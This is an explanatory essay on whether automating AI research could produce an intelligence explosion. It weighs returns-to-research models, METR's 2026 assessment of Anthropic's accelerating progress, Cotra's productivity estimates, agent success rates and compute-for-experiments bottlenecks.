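The exponent λ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that ideas were getting harder to find in many fields, including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping progress at the same rate took substantially more research labor over time.

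Harder ideas don't rule out an explosion, though, because the research workforce can grow too. Suppose chips become twice as good every two years while the number of chip researchers doubles every ten. Each doubling of effort then goes with five doublings of quality, even though ideas are getting harder to find. In the model, this ratio is

*r* = λ ÷ β

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the research those chips can do, assuming that better methods reduce the compute needed to run AI as well as to train it. Progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1, because doubling research effort then more than doubles efficiency over time, which in turn more than doubles research effort.

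Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If *r* is 2, the second doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the first, but the AI workforce is twice as large, so it takes only eight and a half months. The next two doublings take about six months and four months. If *r* is one half, the second doubling takes four times as much work as the first, so it takes two years even with twice the workforce. The third takes four years and the fourth takes eight.

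AI does all the research in both cases, but four doublings of efficiency take about 31 months in the first and 15 years in the second. If the formula held forever, efficiency in the first case would become infinite after about 41 months, so some limit outside the formula would have to stop this growth before then.

### Estimates close to the threshold

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* is in this range and there are no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Progress that takes a year today would then take about five weeks.

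If λ is 1 and efficiency starts out tripling every year, the formula implies that efficiency will be growing ten times as fast after 1.7 years when *r* is 1.9, but only after 4.9 years when *r* is 1.2.

Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but they don't know either rate well. Suppose salaries are a third of a company's research spending, its staff grows 2.5-fold a year and its chips grow 3.3-fold, rates close to those Cunningham and colleagues cite. Its research effort then grows about threefold a year. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, *r* is almost exactly 1. If efficiency grows tenfold, *r* is about 2.1. Published estimates of algorithmic progress include both rates, so researchers can't tell from the available data which side of the threshold AI is on.

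In a more direct calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the gain since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9 percent per point. At 14 points a year, a 15 percent gain per point compounds to a sevenfold increase in productivity each year, and a 9 percent gain to a 3.3-fold increase. They concluded that AI was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the effect had been getting stronger.

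Tadepalli simulated the process many times with different plausible values and got an explosion in 49 percent of the runs. In this model, an explosion requires AI both to become able to do more kinds of research task and to become cheaper to run on the tasks it already does. Tadepalli left out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent an explosion, so 49 percent may be too high.

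An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the cost of the other process hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", since AI is likely to be much better at some parts of the research than at others. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

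### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence about whether the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led several forecasters to move their forecasts earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

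METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading.

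Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks unreleased models rule out the view that there was one step up with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He says someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

Faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused the speed-up. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which removes one alternative explanation. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues based their factor of 1.7 on that guess. But the guess applies only to the current pace, and METR thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

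Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors, and METR adds that much of it was open to several interpretations. Some of the redacted material concerned algorithmic progress and possible bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate *r*. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

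People still supplied the most important ideas. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So AI can already account for most of a speed-up while human researchers remain essential.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the gain at about tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

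Cotra assumes that capability depends on effective compute, which combines training compute and methods. In this scenario, AI speeds up the search for better methods but not the growth of training compute. To double the overall rate of progress, methods have to improve three times as fast if they normally contribute half of it, or two and a half times as fast if they normally contribute two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

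She then assumes that finding better methods takes labor and compute for experiments in equal measure, so that

research output = √(labor × experiments)

If growth in experiments doesn't speed up, doubling research output takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that makes progress twice as fast also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast. Its human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, the gain may need to be around tenfold. Anthropic staff had informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

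Cotra uses "tenfold" to mean that it is as if each researcher did everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and talking. Giving each researcher nine new colleagues would be different, because ten people on a team rarely do ten times as much useful work as one.

The result depends heavily on how much AI has really sped up progress. These are the gains in labor her method requires if methods and training compute normally contribute equally, before any allowance for harder ideas:

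| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in finding better methods | Gain in researchers' labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.7× | 2.4× | 5.8× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the gain in labor could be anywhere from under threefold to over twentyfold, because squaring an uncertain number makes it much more uncertain. Cotra says that substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible, but a reader who remembers only "tenfold" will think the estimate is much more certain than it is.

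### Tasks that AI can do alone

Agents' success rates offer a different way to judge how much AI helps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often OpenAI's agents succeed at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed 46 percent of these without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

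Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the systems that run finished models.

This is far from a tenfold gain. Suppose a researcher's whole job consists of such tasks, and agents finish 46 percent of them instantly but don't help with the rest. The researcher still has to do 54 percent of the work, so the job goes 1.85 times as fast. For the researcher to work ten times as fast, AI would have to save 90 percent of their time across the whole job, including deciding what to work on.

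Cotra's estimate is for Anthropic, so Anthropic's own data are a better comparison. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. By the same calculation, a 26 percent share would make the work go about 1.35 times as fast.

Both calculations leave out a lot of the help that agents give. An agent that gets most of the way through a task can save hours even if a person has to finish it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September with the same main title, reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day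 of human work.

So these data make tenfold look rather high, though they don't refute Cotra's estimate. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. If AI speeds up everything else, researchers will spend a growing share of their time on planning, which will limit the pace of research.

### Compute for experiments

Perhaps the most serious objection to an intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a thousand AI researchers share the chips that a hundred people used before, each can run only a tenth as many experiments. They may have excellent ideas but no way to find out which ones work.

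How much this matters depends on whether labor can substitute for experiments. Under Cotra's formula, ten times as much labor with the same number of experiments increases research output 3.2-fold, and more labor always helps. Suppose instead that

research output = 2 ÷ (1/labor + 1/experiments)

With both inputs starting at 1, tenfold labor now increases output only 1.8-fold, and even infinite labor can't more than double it.

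Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to test whether labor and compute can replace each other in AI research. They got opposite results from two models. In their basic model, labor and compute could replace each other fairly easily. When they accounted for the growing size of the best AI models, labor and compute were complements, so a shortage of one limited the value of the other.

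The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments. If they have to test ideas at close to full scale, each experiment needs more compute as models grow. Chan and colleagues say that, based on the limited data available, this would rule out an intelligence explosion driven only by software. But they also argue that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and that automated researchers might get better at it.

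There is good reason to doubt that this will be enough, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and enormous at scale. An automated laboratory that ran millions of tiny experiments might discard an equally important idea because it looked unremarkable. In Forethought's podcast discussion *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson consider what such ideas mean for AI researchers with small experiment budgets.

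Companies can't free up many chips by training fewer finished models, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Moving all of that to experiments would give them about a ninth more compute.

METR's result is some evidence against the most severe version of the bottleneck. By Cotra's reasoning, if AI really doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, better methods must have been arriving at least two and a half times as fast. Under the second formula, that is possible only if experiments increased as well. But if the true speed-up was only 1.3, methods needed to arrive just 1.6 times as fast, and a fourfold gain in labor would be enough even with the bottleneck. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further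 acceleration over the next year. A bottleneck could still matter at much higher speeds, such as ten times the old pace.

A large training run can also take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't make it finish sooner. Developers can improve a model after its main training run instead of starting again, or find methods that need less training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go.

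### How much people think AI helps them

People are not very good at judging how much faster AI makes them. METR ran an experiment with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR began a new experiment in August 2025. But *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new data are unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and losing them probably made the measured benefit too small.

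Without good experiments, researchers have mostly had to ask people. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said AI made them work three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These figures can differ because people may use AI to do additional tasks that matter less. METR gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures. It had also criticized a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

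In April 2026, people at Anthropic were reporting a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that this was very unlikely if it meant AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Cotra uses "tenfold" in the same sense, so the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff only weakly supports her estimate.

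Counting code avoids relying on opinions but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

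METR's main measurement, a faster rise in benchmark scores, doesn't depend on employees' self-reports. But the guess that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up may depend on them, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted evidence was people's impressions.

### Tasks with clear answers

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure. A model could get much better at these without doing an employee's job any better, and in late 2026 AI was still much weaker at work that needs judgment. METR says that the link to wider abilities is uncertain and that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated.

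This objection is stronger against predictions about the economy than against the loop itself. AI only needs to be good at AI research to speed it up, and much of that research has clear answers. An agent can change training code, run it, and see whether the loss falls. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms while its other abilities lag behind. Biology might benefit little, because experiments on living things are slow and expensive no matter how clever the researcher is.

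But AI research also involves judgment about which questions are worth months of effort and a large share of a company's chips. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas would work. If that ability becomes reliable, the objection will be much weaker. If it doesn't, AI research will probably speed up for a while and then slow down as people struggle to make decisions fast enough.

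### A jump or a steep curve?

In the returns model, progress accelerates rather than jumps, even when *r* is well above 1. In the earlier case where *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency increases the pace by 41 percent, and the pace takes about 20 months to double. Someone who measured efficiency every month would see the curve get steeper long before it became nearly vertical.

One sudden change that could cause a jump is the automation of the last few research tasks. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest, research goes at most ten times as fast. At 99 percent the limit is a hundredfold, and at 100 percent human labor no longer limits the speed. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands.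 If the last tasks were automated within a month, research labor could increase a thousandfold in that time.

Much of the gain would probably come before full automation, as Christiano would expect, because companies already use AI for part of the work. Experiments and training time would also limit how much the new AI workforce could speed up research. Even under Cotra's fairly generous formula, a thousandfold increase in labor with the same experiments raises research output about 32-fold, though that would still be an extraordinary change.

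The wave of mathematical results in 2026 is a reason to take the possibility of an abrupt jump seriously. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to fit a great deal of progress into a single year. If many open problems in AI research are similarly difficult, steadily improving AI could start solving them all at about the same time, as it seems to have done in mathematics. But testing a new training method requires chips for training runs, whereas testing a proof requires only enough to check its logic.

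Gradual progress inside a company could also look like a jump to outsiders. Suppose a company is making progress at ten times the old rate. If it releases a model every three months, each release contains two and a half years of progress at the old rate. If it releases nothing for a year, the next model contains ten years of progress. By AI Impacts' formula that is a nine-year jump, just below the threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

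Insiders may not recognize an acceleration immediately either. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date of those models.
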